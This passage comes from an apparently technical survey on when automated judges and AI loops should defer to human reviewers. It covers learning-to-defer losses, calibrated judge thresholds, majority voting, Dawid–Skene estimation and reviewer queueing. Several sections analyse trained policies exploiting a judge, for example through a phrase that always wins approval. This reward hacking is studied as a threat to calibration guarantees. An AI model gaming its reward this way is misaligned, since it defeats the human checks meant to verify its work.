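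Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, define the quantity to minimise as the error rate of the whole system:

$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y]\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=0]+\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=1]\big]$$

Here *h*(*x*) is the machine's answer, *m* is the person's, *y* is the correct one, and *r*(*x*) is 1 when the machine defers to the person. The best rule is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the machine. The second term can also include a penalty for the person's time.

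This error rate is hard to optimise directly because it jumps whenever a decision flips. Mozannar and Sontag instead treat "defer" (written ⊥) as one more possible answer and train the model on a smooth substitute:

$$L_{\text{CE}}=-\log\frac{e^{g_y(x)}}{\sum_{k}e^{g_k(x)}}-\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log\frac{e^{g_\perp(x)}}{\sum_{k}e^{g_k(x)}}$$

The model gives every answer *k*, including ⊥ (defer), a score *g*ₖ. The first term of the loss raises the score of the correct answer on every example. The second raises the score of deferring, but only on examples the person got right. With enough data, minimising this loss leads to the best rule. A further weight can shrink the first term on examples the person gets right, so that a small model is fitted mainly to the rest.

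They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, with a simulated person who gave the same mix of answers as real crowdworkers. This person was right on 95.2% of images overall, but only 91.0% of cats. The combined system reached 96.3%. A system that estimated the machine's and the person's confidence separately reached 95.1%, slightly less than the person alone. However, the combined system deferred to the person on 48% of images, compared with 21% for the other system, and the scores did not account for the person's time.

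Madras and colleagues also used simulated decision-makers, trained on criminal justice and health records. In one experiment, they flipped the decision-maker's answers for one group of people 30% of the time, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The best combined systems still did better than either alone, because they deferred more often on the group where the decision-maker was reliable.

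The reviewer's accuracy can also depend on what they see. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that chooses both the expert and the information to give them, and adds a penalty for each. Suppose preparing force readings adds 2 to the expected loss of a review but raises the reviewer's accuracy on the pressing question from 0.74 to 0.97. Overall, the expected loss of a review falls from 31 to 10, so the loop should now ask.

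A reviewer's accuracy can also change over time. The rule in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) compares the machine's accuracy with the reviewer's current accuracy, so a threshold based on a fresh reviewer would be too high for a tired one.

### The cost of collecting expert answers

Learning to defer requires training examples that include both the correct answer and the person's answer. With several experts, standard training requires every expert to answer every example, which could take more of their time than the finished system saves.

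*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that asks at most one expert about each example. A routing rule decides which expert gets which case, and the algorithm keeps a set of rules that still fit the data. For each new example, it picks an expert at random, and the more the remaining rules disagree about that expert, the more likely it is to ask. Answers that had a low chance of being collected count for more in training, which keeps the estimates unbiased.

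Across ten public datasets, this reached about the same accuracy as standard training with fewer than 40% of the queries. Much of the saving comes from querying at most one expert per example. With two experts, this limit alone halves the number of queries, and careful selection reduces it to roughly 35–40% of the original number. With 26 experts, the limit alone cuts queries by 96%.

Each simulated expert was always right about one category and guessed on the others, which makes their strengths unusually easy to learn. The method also assumes the correct answers are already known and only the experts' answers are hard to obtain. In a reward loop, the correct answer is often a human judgment as well, so the person who set the task would have to label a set of cases before the loop could learn which reviewers to trust with which questions.

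### A threshold with a guarantee

A simpler approach leaves the judge unchanged and uses labelled cases only to set its threshold. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) does this in a way that guarantees a chosen level of agreement with people. Its judges compare two responses, and the label is the human preference, decided by majority where several people rated the pair.

The first step is to improve the judge's confidence score with a method called Simulated Annotators. This method prompts the judge five times, each time with five example verdicts from a different human annotator, and asks it to predict that annotator's choice. The confidence is the average probability for the winning response. If the five probabilities are 0.90, 0.80, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.75, the confidence is 0.80.

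For GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot responses, this cut the calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095. The error still fell to 0.113 when the example verdicts had random labels, so most of the improvement on this dataset seems to come from varying the prompt, and imitating real annotators adds a little more.

To choose the threshold, Jung and colleagues use a calibration set of about 500 pairs with human labels. They start with a very high threshold and lower it step by step. At each step, they count the verdicts that pass (*n*) and the disagreements with people among them (*k*), then calculate a cautious upper limit on the true disagreement rate:

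$$\hat R^{+}=\sup\big\{R:\ P(\text{Bin}(n,R)\le k)\ge\delta\big\}$$

The limit is the highest disagreement rate *R* at which seeing *k* or fewer disagreements in *n* verdicts has a probability of at least *δ*. The search ends at the first threshold whose limit exceeds the tolerated rate *α*, and the threshold tested just before it is the one to use.

Suppose the target is 90% agreement, so *α* is 0.10, and *δ* is also 0.10. The counts below are invented.

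| Threshold | Verdicts that pass | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 4 | 4% | 7.8% | Continue |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6% | 9% | Continue |
| 0.85 | 300 | 27 | 9% | 11.5% | Stop, and use 0.90 |

The observed rate at 0.85 is still below 10%, but 300 verdicts are too few to rule out a true rate above 10%. The resulting guarantee is

$$P\big(\text{judge agrees with people}\mid\text{confidence}\ge\hat\lambda\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

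where *λ̂* is the chosen threshold. It holds with probability at least 1 − *δ* over the random choice of calibration cases, so with *δ* at 0.10, up to one calibration in ten may produce a threshold that misses the target.

The full system tries cheaper judges first. Mistral-7B decides a case if its confidence is high enough. Otherwise the case goes to GPT-3.5-turbo, and then to GPT-4-turbo if needed. If none of them is confident enough, the system leaves the case undecided. Each judge has its own threshold, set on the cases that the earlier judges did not decide. Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits between calibration and test cases. The table shows coverage and how often the target was met.

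| Method | Summaries, target 90%: coverage | Target met | Chatbot responses, target 85%: coverage | Target met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decides everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, threshold equal to the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold from the observed rate | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Full system | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Thresholds that took the observed rate at face value met the target only about half the time. The full system met it in about nine runs out of ten, the rate set by *δ*, with similar coverage. On the chatbot responses, GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the decisions, and average agreement was 85.8%, compared with about 78% when GPT-4 decided everything.

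However, the system leaves 37% to 44% of cases undecided, and people also find those cases harder. On chatbot responses, an average of 90% of annotators agreed with the majority when the system had decided the case, but only 82% when it had not. The *e* in the basic rule should therefore be estimated from deferred cases. If a mistake costs 100 and a review costs 5, raising *e* from 0.10 to 0.18 lowers the threshold from 0.85 to 0.77.

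The guarantee covers average agreement across all automatically decided cases. A judge could meet a 90% target and still be wrong about nearly every case of excessive force, if such cases were rare. The target also measures agreement with people, who may all miss the same fault.

Later work keeps the same structure. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) trains a separate model to estimate confidence. On four datasets, this method met its targets more reliably than Simulated Annotators. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an uncertain judge first searches the web and flags the case for a person only if it remains uncertain. Both methods still need labelled cases similar to those the judge will evaluate.

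### Handing over partway through

The methods so far apply once a verdict is finished. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) considers a small language model that can hand a task to a stronger one partway through writing its answer. The system keeps a running estimate, called the competence posterior, of the probability that the small model will succeed. It learns this estimate from past attempts with known outcomes, using signals such as how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next words.

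When the answer is complete, the system should hand over if the estimate is below

$$q-\frac{\gamma}{L}$$

where *q* is the stronger model's accuracy and *γ* the cost of using it. This is the basic rule again, with *q* = 1 − *e* and *γ* = *c*. Before the end, two further considerations pull in opposite directions. Writing the rest of the answer costs something, which favours handing over early. But the next few words may show whether the attempt is going well, which favours waiting.

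In Shaikh's main simulation, each step had a very low cost, so waiting was usually best. The ideal threshold stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 while the small model wrote its answer, then jumped to 0.75 at the end. A rule that ignored the value of waiting started with a threshold of 0.83 and handed over 62% of tasks after the first word. It reached 93.4% accuracy at a computing cost of 0.129 per task, while the ideal schedule reached 96.0% at 0.111. When Shaikh raised the cost of each step tenfold, the ideal threshold was close to 1 for the first half of the answer, so the small model should hand over at once.

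A training run could work the same way, although nobody has tested this. If training a little longer takes few resources, the loop should interrupt a person only when the run is almost certain to fail, and apply the full threshold when deciding whether to accept the policy. If training takes a lot of resources, the loop should ask a person before starting.

Shaikh also proves a limit on the damage from a badly calibrated estimate. At the break-even threshold for a choice between handing over now and finishing alone, the extra expected cost is at most

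$$L\;\mathbb{E}\big[|B-\hat B|\big]$$

where *B* is the true probability of success given the signals and *B̂* is the system's estimate. If a mistake costs 100 and the estimates are off by 0.05 on average, the extra cost could be as much as 5 per case, the price of a review in the earlier examples.

Confident mistakes did the most damage in the simulation. Shaikh gave some failing attempts the same signals as successful ones. As the share of failures with these signals rose from 0% to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the system asked for help in 37% of tasks instead of 47%. A reward refinement loop might also ask for help less often when its policy exploits the judge.

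The only test on real models used 257 short programming tasks. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 62.3% of them, and one with 7 billion solved 80.9%. Handing over to the larger model at a fixed threshold raised accuracy to 74.7%, and the two models together generated about as many tokens as the small model did alone. Waiting for complete answers before handing over took 41% more tokens for about the same accuracy. Each token from the larger model takes more computation, so these counts understate the computation needed for handing over.

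The stronger model solved only 54 of the 97 tasks that the small one failed, so its accuracy on the tasks that needed help was well below 80.9%. This again shows why *e* should come from deferred cases. The test didn't use the theory's changing threshold or measure the effect of poor calibration. It also handed tasks to a model, so it can't show how well the method works with a person.

### Why a guarantee can lapse when the policy changes

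*Trust or Escalate* requires the calibration cases and the later cases to come from the same source. A reward loop breaks this requirement because each revision trains a new policy that behaves differently. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), which studies robots moving among people and other agents, notes that every policy update violates the assumption behind such guarantees. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) likewise treats a threshold calibrated under one policy as valid only for that policy.

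The earlier example of a phrase that always wins the judge's approval shows how far agreement can fall after a revision. Suppose responses with the phrase account for 2% of the judge's confident verdicts, and the judge agrees with people on 94% of the rest. Overall agreement is about 92%, which meets a 90% target. If a revision raises the phrase's share to 20%, agreement at the same threshold falls to 75%. The rising exploitation rates that Mahmoud and colleagues measured with the weak judge suggest that such a change is realistic.

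Jung and colleagues tested how their method handles a change of source by calibrating it on responses from one group of chatbots and applying it to responses from another. It still met its target in more than 90% of runs, although coverage at the 85% target was 55%, compared with 63% in the main experiment. This is encouraging for mild changes, but unlike a loop's policy, those chatbots had not been trained to raise this judge's scores.

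Learned deferral may be fragile too. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025), such methods performed poorly on images with added blur or noise. One of them sometimes deferred less often when the researchers lowered the penalty for deferring.

A learned reward model has the same problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that if the reward model learns only from the original policy's responses, training may fail to reach the best policy even with unlimited data. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the current policy's responses during training, which led to better policies. But adaptation doesn't measure how often the reward model agrees with people, so the loop would still need new labels to set a threshold.

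### What recalibration would require

The most reliable remedy is to collect new human labels after each revision. These labels must come from a random sample of the new policy's cases. Labels from triggered queries are unsuitable because the trigger selects doubtful cases, while the threshold's guarantee applies to confident ones.

The formula for the upper limit gives the number of labels needed. With *δ* at 0.10, showing 90% agreement takes at least 22 confident verdicts, even if people agree with all of them. Showing 95% takes at least 45, and 99% takes at least 230. If the judge's true agreement rate is 95%, confirming a 90% target would typically take about 100 labels. That many is enough to check one existing threshold, but searching for a new one takes more, and Jung and colleagues used 500.

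The risk of setting a bad threshold also adds up over repeated checks. If each of five revisions has a 10% chance of producing a bad threshold, the chance of at least one could be as high as 50%. To keep the total risk to at most 10%, the loop could set *δ* to 0.02 for each revision, which raises the minimum number of labels for a 90% target from 22 to 38.

The loop shouldn't use the same labels to improve the reward and then to certify the threshold. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) explains that when a policy depends on earlier observations, the new data depend on the old, and ordinary corrections for a change in the data don't account for this. The simplest solution is to use separate labels for certification and collect new ones for each policy.

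Researchers have also proposed ways to get by with fewer new labels:

- **Reweighting old labels.** The loop can give more weight to old cases that the new policy is more likely to produce. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) discusses such corrections for policies that act in an environment, where the situations reached change as well as the actions. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) says that the difficulty of calculating the weights has held these methods back in practice. For a 500-token response, an average difference of 0.1 in log-probability per token produces a weight of about 5 × 10²¹, so a single case could outweigh all the others. Old labels also contain no information about an exploit that the old policy never used.
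- **Adding a safety margin.** The two papers on robot control limit how much an error score can grow when the policy changes by a given amount, then add that much to the threshold. This suits small adjustments to a controller. Eureka trains a new policy for every reward, and nobody has established a useful limit on how much a judge's errors could change between two such policies.
- **Adjusting the threshold continuously.** The loop can tighten the threshold after mistakes and relax it after correct verdicts. According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one such method guarantees only the long-run average error rate. The threshold could still be wrong in the round that produces the final policy.

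Whether recalibration is worthwhile depends on how many verdicts the judge makes between revisions. In rubric training, the judge may score thousands of responses with the same rubric, so collecting 100 labels to check whether its confident verdicts are still reliable adds little work by comparison. A robot loop that trains eight policies in each of five rounds needs only about 40 comparisons to choose its winners. Labelling 500 pairs of 35-second clips for one calibration would take nearly ten hours of viewing, so it would be faster to have a person make all 40 comparisons.

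## Deciding how many people to ask and combining their answers

If a person makes all 40 comparisons, the loop no longer has to calibrate its judge, but the person will sometimes be wrong too. More reviewers can correct some of those mistakes. Most of the evidence on how many to ask comes from crowdsourcing, in which many people do small tasks online, as volunteers or for a few cents each.

### What a majority vote adds

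Suppose every reviewer is right with probability *p* and they make mistakes independently. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the chance that the majority of 2*N* + 1 reviewers is right:

$$q=\sum_{i=0}^{N}\binom{2N+1}{i}\,p^{\,2N+1-i}(1-p)^{i}$$

If each reviewer is independently right 80% of the time, all three are right in 51.2% of cases and exactly two are right in 38.4%, so a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time. A majority of five is right 94.2% of the time. Adding reviewers helps less when each is less accurate. At 60% accuracy, a majority of three is right only 64.8% of the time, and below 50%, adding reviewers makes the result worse.

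The extra accuracy from more reviewers may not be worth the time. If a mistake counts as a loss of 100 and each review as a loss of 5, the expected loss is 20 + 5 = 25 with one reviewer and 10.4 + 15 = 25.4 with three. If a mistake counts as a loss of 1,000 instead, the expected loss is lowest with nine reviewers.

The loop can ask two reviewers first and call a third only if they disagree. This always gives the same verdict as a vote of three, but takes only 2.32 answers on average. The expected total falls to 22, which is better than asking either one or three reviewers every time.

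If one reviewer is known to be much more accurate than the others, the loop may do best to ask only that person. Sheng and colleagues' formula for unequal reviewers gives a majority vote of three people with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% an accuracy of 90.2%, so the two weaker reviewers add almost nothing. If the accuracies are 95%, 80% and 65%, the majority is right only 91% of the time, so the best reviewer should decide alone.

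### Mistakes that reviewers share

People often find the same cases hard, so their mistakes are not independent. In the table's invented scenarios, each reviewer is right 80% of the time on average, but the distribution of mistakes varies.

| Where the mistakes fall | One reviewer | Three | Five | Eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly across all cases | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.8% |
| Only on the harder half of cases, where each reviewer is right 60% of the time | 80% | 82.4% | 84.1% | 87.7% |
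| On one clip in ten that misleads everyone, and evenly across the rest | 80% | 86.9% | 89.0% | 90.0% |

More votes improve accuracy slowly when some cases are merely hard. But they can't correct an error caused by a camera angle that hides the outcome from everyone, so accuracy in that situation never rises above 90%.

Dai, Lin and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based control of workflows for crowdsourcing*, found a similar ceiling with real people. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to choose the better of two descriptions for each of 20 images. After removing five spammers, they had 45 workers. The majority vote agreed with three experts on 80% of the pairs, and it usually missed the four pairs on which the crowd as a whole disagreed with the experts. A model that accounted for each worker's accuracy reached 79.3% with only 11 votes, so the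 other 34 added almost nothing.

Asking the question in a different way can provide more independent evidence. Dai and colleagues built a system that identifies what a name in a sentence refers to. It can ask workers to pick the matching Wikipedia article or to choose a set of category tags, and it switches from one question to the other when the answers are mixed. They report that it makes half as many errors as the best earlier method. Similarly, if a robot might be pressing too hard, a loop could show one reviewer the video and another the force readings.

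### Estimating error rates without an answer key

To weight reviewers by accuracy, a loop must estimate that accuracy, usually without a set of cases with known answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for medical records, where clinicians may record different answers about the same patient and nobody knows the true one.

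Their method starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote. It then alternates between two steps. In one, it estimates each person's error rates as if the current answers were right. In the other, it uses those error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer:

$$P(z=k\mid y)\;\propto\;\pi_k\prod_{j}\theta_{j,k}(y_j)$$

Here *z* is the true answer, *π*ₖ is the share of cases whose true answer is *k*, and *θ*ⱼ,ₖ(*y*ⱼ) is the probability that reviewer *j* gives the answer *y*ⱼ when the truth is *k*. The steps repeat until the estimates converge. Each reviewer has separate error rates for each true answer, so the method can represent a reviewer who recognises natural movement reliably but often misses unnatural movement.

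Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each judge whether the movement in 20 clips is natural. The majority calls ten clips natural and ten unnatural. In each group of ten, all three agree on three clips, Ana is outvoted on one, Ben on three and Cara on three. If the majority is treated as correct, the first estimates of accuracy are 90% for Ana and 70% each for Ben and Cara, on both natural and unnatural clips.

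Now take the clip that Ana called unnatural and the other two called natural. The two possibilities have these weights:

- Natural: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0245
- Unnatural: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0405

The clip therefore has a 62% probability of being unnatural, so the method overrules the majority. After it recalculates the probability for every clip this way, Ben's and Cara's estimated accuracies fall to 63%, while Ana's stays at about 90%. In the next round, the probability that the clip is unnatural rises to 75%.

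The procedure, which Dawid and Skene describe as a "slow but sure" way to find the estimates that best fit the answers, can produce implausible estimates when there are few cases. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, which describes a software package for such models, warns that the procedure often produces error rates of exactly 0 or 1, and that this happened in the original paper. If Ana had never been outvoted, the method would have rated her as infallible, and no number of other reviewers could have overruled her. By default, the package avoids this by using Bayesian estimates, which allow for the chance that a perfect record is partly luck.

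The method also assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently once the true answer is fixed. If Ben and Cara make the same mistake because they saw the same misleading video, their agreement counts as evidence against Ana. A few audited cases with trusted answers would help reveal such shared mistakes.

### Relabelling an old case or labelling a new one

When a loop collects human answers to train a reward model or a judge, it can next ask about a case already labelled or a new one. Sheng and colleagues compared these options on 12 standard datasets by hiding the true labels and supplying labels that were wrong at a fixed rate.

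Whether it was better to get more labels for the same cases or to add new cases depended on how noisy the labels were and how much the model could still learn from new cases. On a mushroom dataset with 100 cases and labels that were right 60% of the time, getting more labels for the same cases worked better. With 50 cases and labels that were right 80% of the time, adding cases worked better.

The cost of obtaining a case also matters. In one experiment, a new case cost three times as much as a label, so a case with five labels cost 8 units and a case with one label cost 4. Single labelling therefore produced twice as many cases for the same money, but when labels were 60% accurate, five labels per case still did better on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. In a reward loop, another clip of an existing policy takes almost no compute, but a clip of a new policy requires a training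 run, so relabelling is more attractive when the loop would otherwise have to train more policies.

Sheng and colleagues also tested which cases to relabel. Choosing those with the most evenly split votes eventually did worse than going through all the cases in turn. If labels are right 60% of the time, a case with 600 votes for one answer and 400 for the other is practically certain, but the method kept requesting labels for such cases because their votes were split. It never returned to cases where all three votes agreed, although the answer there is still wrong 23% of the time if both answers were equally likely at the start.

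A better score estimates the probability that the current majority would lose if voting continued. For *a* majority votes and *b* minority votes, it is the probability that a number drawn from a Beta(*a* + 1, *b* + 1) distribution falls below one half. The score is 31% for a 2–1 vote, 6% for a 3–0 vote and almost zero for a 600–400 vote.

The table shows the average accuracy of the models trained on the resulting labels, with each label right 60% of the time.

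| How the next case was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Each case in turn | 73.65% |
| Uncertainty about the votes | 76.35% |
| The trained model's uncertainty about the case | 78.77% |
| Both kinds of uncertainty combined | 79.46% |

These labellers were simulated. They were equally accurate on every case and made mistakes independently of one another. Sheng and colleagues expected real people to make some of the same mistakes, which would make relabelling less useful than it appears in the table.

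If the loop only has to choose between two finished policies, the problem is simpler. A second opinion on that pair can change the choice, but a label on another pair can do so only if the loop uses it to improve its judge.

### Buying answers one at a time

After each answer, a system can calculate whether another is worth paying for, instead of following a fixed rule such as calling a third reviewer only after a disagreement. *Decision-Theoretic Control of Crowd-Sourced Workflows* (Dai, Mausam and Weld, 2010) introduced TurKontrol, a planner that does this, and the 2013 paper developed it further.

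For a question with two possible answers, the planner keeps a belief about which answer is right and how difficult the question is. The difficulty *d* runs from 0 to 1, and a worker's chance of being right is

$$a(d,\gamma)=\tfrac12\big(1+(1-d)^{\gamma}\big)$$

where a higher *γ* means a more error-prone worker. If *γ* is 1, the worker is right 90% of the time at a difficulty of 0.2 and 60% at a difficulty of 0.8. Conflicting votes therefore suggest that the question is hard and that the next vote will also be less reliable. The planner compares the expected penalty for a wrong answer with the cost of more votes, then either buys a vote or submits an answer. In simulations, its advantage over a simple majority vote was largest at medium difficulty. Easy questions needed no careful planning, and on the hardest ones more votes hardly helped.

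Dai and colleagues also ran TurKontrol on Mechanical Turk with a task that resembles reward refinement. One worker improved the description of an image, others voted on whether the new version was better, and the process repeated. An improvement cost 5 cents and a vote 1 cent. After each step, the planner could buy a vote, buy another improvement or stop.

Across 40 images, the planner produced descriptions with an average quality of 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. A fixed policy that bought two votes per round, plus a third when the first two disagreed, averaged 0.60 for the same money. The fixed policy had to spend 28.7% more to match the planner's quality.

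The planner bought no votes in the first two rounds because it estimated that most early edits would be improvements. It bought more in later rounds, when edits were more likely to make the description worse. A reward loop could also save human review for later rounds, when the best candidates are closer together. But that would be risky if the policy might learn to exploit the reward early, because the planner's schedule depends on early edits usually being improvements.

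*Combining Human and Machine Intelligence in Large-scale Crowdsourcing* (Kamar, Hacker and Horvitz, 2012) applied the same idea to Galaxy Zoo, where volunteers classify images of galaxies. Its system predicts the final classification from the votes so far and 453 features that software measured in each image. It also predicts the next vote, and asks for another vote if the value of information exceeds the cost.

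Kamar and colleagues replayed 44,350 recorded votes on 1,000 galaxies. The system reached 95% accuracy with 23% of the votes and needed 47% to match the accuracy of using them all. Accuracy here means agreement with the volunteers' final classification, which required 80% of them to agree. When votes were expensive, it was best to ask nobody and rely on the image features.

The calculation has to account for many future votes. For some galaxies, even ten identical votes in a row would not have changed the system's prediction, so a method that valued only the next few votes would have stopped too early. Krueger and colleagues saw the same problem in their simulations. Kamar and colleagues' most successful method simulated complete sequences of future votes and found the best stopping point in each one with hindsight. This method overestimates the value of continuing, because a real system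 must choose whether to stop before the later votes arrive.

Galaxies that never reached 80% agreement counted as "undecidable". The system could predict this outcome too, so it could stop collecting votes on a galaxy when the volunteers were unlikely ever to agree.

### A simple stopping rule

These planners need a lot of past data. Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Crowdsourcing Algorithms for the Bandit Survey Problem*, propose a rule that needs only the vote count. For a question with two answers, the system stops when

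$$|n_A-n_B|>C\sqrt{n}$$

where *n*_A and *n*_B are the votes for each answer, *n* is the total and *C* sets how cautious the rule is. The square root is there because the lead that chance alone would produce grows at about that rate. With *C* = 1.5, voting stops at 3–0, 5–1 or 7–2, but continues at 3–1 or 4–2. Raising *C* lowers the error rate but requires more votes on average. Abraham and colleagues report that the rule worked well in their experiments.

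If the vote stays close, a loop using this rule could keep asking people indefinitely, so it also needs a limit. *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) describes a method that chooses when to stop and which worker to ask next, and caps the number of labels at perhaps ten per item.

The best person to ask can change as the votes come in. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (Abraham, Alonso and colleagues, 2014) analysed 250,000 answers from 3,000 workers on Microsoft's internal crowdsourcing platform. Good and poor workers did about equally well on easy questions, but the good ones did much better on hard ones. The paper therefore proposes a rule that treats each question as easy at first and gives the better workers more weight as voting continues. A reward loop could similarly start with whoever is available and ask its best reviewer after a disagreement.

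### When people want different things

All these methods assume the question has a right answer. Abraham and colleagues (2013) require every group of workers to favour the same answer, because otherwise the goal of the vote is unclear. If users want the Ant to lie in different postures, for example, collecting more votes only confirms that they disagree.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI judges for software, shows how common such splits can be. Researchers usually combine several people's ratings into a median or mean and treat the result as the truth, which the paper calls the "ground-truth illusion". In one dataset, six people rated 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to changes in code, on a scale from 0 to 4. For half of the messages, their ratings of how well the message explained the reason for the change differed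 by at least two points. The overall agreement score was 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so someone who saw only that score would have little sign of these differences.

Pooling can also make a judge look better than people. On those contested messages, GPT-4's agreement with the median rating was 0.63, while people's agreement with one another was 0.40. This comparison favours GPT-4 because a median is steadier than any one person's rating. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, human agreement rose to 0.57, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

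Choosing cases that the raters disagree on creates a second bias, because it guarantees that those raters will score poorly against one another. On contested code summaries, GPT-4-turbo seemed to be much better than people at judging whether a summary covered the right content, but a person whose ratings weren't used to select the summaries had a similar lead. A loop's designer therefore shouldn't replace reviewers with a judge just because it matches their median on disputed cases.

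Some disagreement still comes from mistakes, and the study can't determine how much. A loop could check whether a particular disagreement does by showing the reviewers what they may have missed, such as the force readings or a better camera angle, and asking again. If their answers converge, at least one had probably made a mistake, but if they still disagree, they probably want different things. Nobody has tested this procedure in a reward loop.

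### Choosing whose preferences count

When the disagreement is about what people want, somebody has to decide how much weight each person gets. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes that choice explicit. In its setting, an AI model predicts each person's preferences between pairs of responses, and a limited budget pays for real answers to some comparisons. The predictions are worse for some people than for others, so how the budget is spent affects whose preferences the training data represents accurately.

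Their method, WAPA, gives each person *i* a score *U*ᵢ for how accurately the data represents them. It then chooses the questions that most increase

$$J=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{(U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho}}{\rho}$$

The weight *w*ᵢ is higher for people in groups the designer wants to favour. The number *ρ* controls how much priority goes to people whom the data currently represents badly, and *ε* is a small constant. With *ρ* = 1, equal improvements count the same for people with equal weights. The paper's main alternative is *ρ* = −5 with *ε* = 0.5, which makes a small improvement for someone with a score of 0.7 count about 2.5 times as much as the same improvement for someone with a score of 0.9. The true scores aren't known before asking, so WAPA estimates them from the predictions of three other AI models.

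The two priorities can conflict. When Ding and colleagues doubled the weight of a randomly chosen 10% of people and kept *ρ* at 1, that group received more than a third of the questions. The data represented the group better but became less accurate on average and for the worst-represented people. Lowering *ρ* to −5 recovered some of the lost accuracy but reduced the group's gain.

The researchers then trained language models on the data. With real answers for 20% of the comparisons and AI predictions for the rest, WAPA achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement from using real answers for every comparison. Choosing the comparisons on which the AI model was most uncertain achieved 40% to 49%. The weights mattered much less after training. In the two datasets where the researchers varied them, no measure changed by more than 0.13 percentage points across four settings.

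The "real" answers came from a dataset of synthetic preferences, so the experiment shows that the method can allocate questions but not that it represents actual people fairly. The method also leaves the choice of weights to the designer. Unlike a language model, which can give different users different responses, a single robot policy has to move in one way. If users disagree about how the Ant should lie, the loop must either train separate policies or have the person responsible for the task choose.

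### Where reward review differs from crowd work

Galaxy Zoo had an average of 44 votes per galaxy in the test data, and a vote on an image description cost 1 cent. But a reward loop may have only one or two reviewers who know the task. Each comparison requires watching two 35-second clips, so 40 comparisons take one person about 47 minutes and three people about 2 hours 20 minutes in total. With so few people and cases, Dawid and Skene's method would give very uncertain estimates of each reviewer's error rate.

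Crowd tasks are also separate, so a volunteer's mistake about one galaxy doesn't change the next image. In a reward loop, a wrong answer can determine which reward the language model rewrites, and the mistake may affect every later video. A second opinion is therefore more valuable early in the search, whereas TurKontrol buys no votes in the first rounds. The reviewer may also get used to an odd gait after several rounds, so it would help to have someone new compare the final policies.

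Asking one person at a time requires fewer answers but adds delays. If training has to wait a day for each reply, asking two people at once may be better, even though the second answer will often be unnecessary.

The assumption of a single right answer is most doubtful for style. The two BIRD raters agreed much less about naturalness than about completion. A third reviewer or a sensor reading can settle a disagreement about whether an arm pressed its button. If reviewers disagree about how a humanoid should walk, the loop should show both clips to the person who set the task and record the answer as a requirement for later rounds.

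## Sharing one reviewer among many loops

The person who set a task may be running a dozen loops, and while they answer one loop's question, the others wait. The basic rule for deferral assigns each question a fixed penalty *c* for the reviewer's time. That penalty is too low when other questions are waiting, because it leaves out the delay to the other loops.

*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, models requests for human help as a queue. Suppose questions arrive at random times and each takes a random amount of time to answer, averaging 10 minutes. Standard queueing formulas then give these results for a single reviewer.

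| Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait before a review starts | Total delay that one extra question adds to the others |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 80% | 40 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 30 minutes | 15 hours |
| 95% | 3 hours 10 minutes | 63 hours |

The review itself takes 10 minutes in every row. A slightly more sensitive trigger does little harm when the reviewer is busy half the time, but it can stall every loop when the reviewer is busy 95% of the time. If questions arrive faster than the reviewer can answer them, the queue keeps growing. Under *SARC*, designers therefore have to choose the trigger and the number of reviewers together.

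### Search, work or ask

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study several AI agents that share one person. (This team is separate from the two groups of Wang and colleagues in earlier sections.) In their main example, each agent makes a purchase for a manager but lacks one requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. In each period, the agent can search old records for the requirement or do work that doesn't depend on it, such as comparing prices. It can also send the manager a question and carry on while it waits.

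The manager is available in each period with probability *a* and answers at most one question at a time. A central controller makes all the decisions and tries to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i\big(w_iC_i+c_iN_i^{S}+\kappa_iN_i^{Q}\big)+\eta N^{H}\Big]$$

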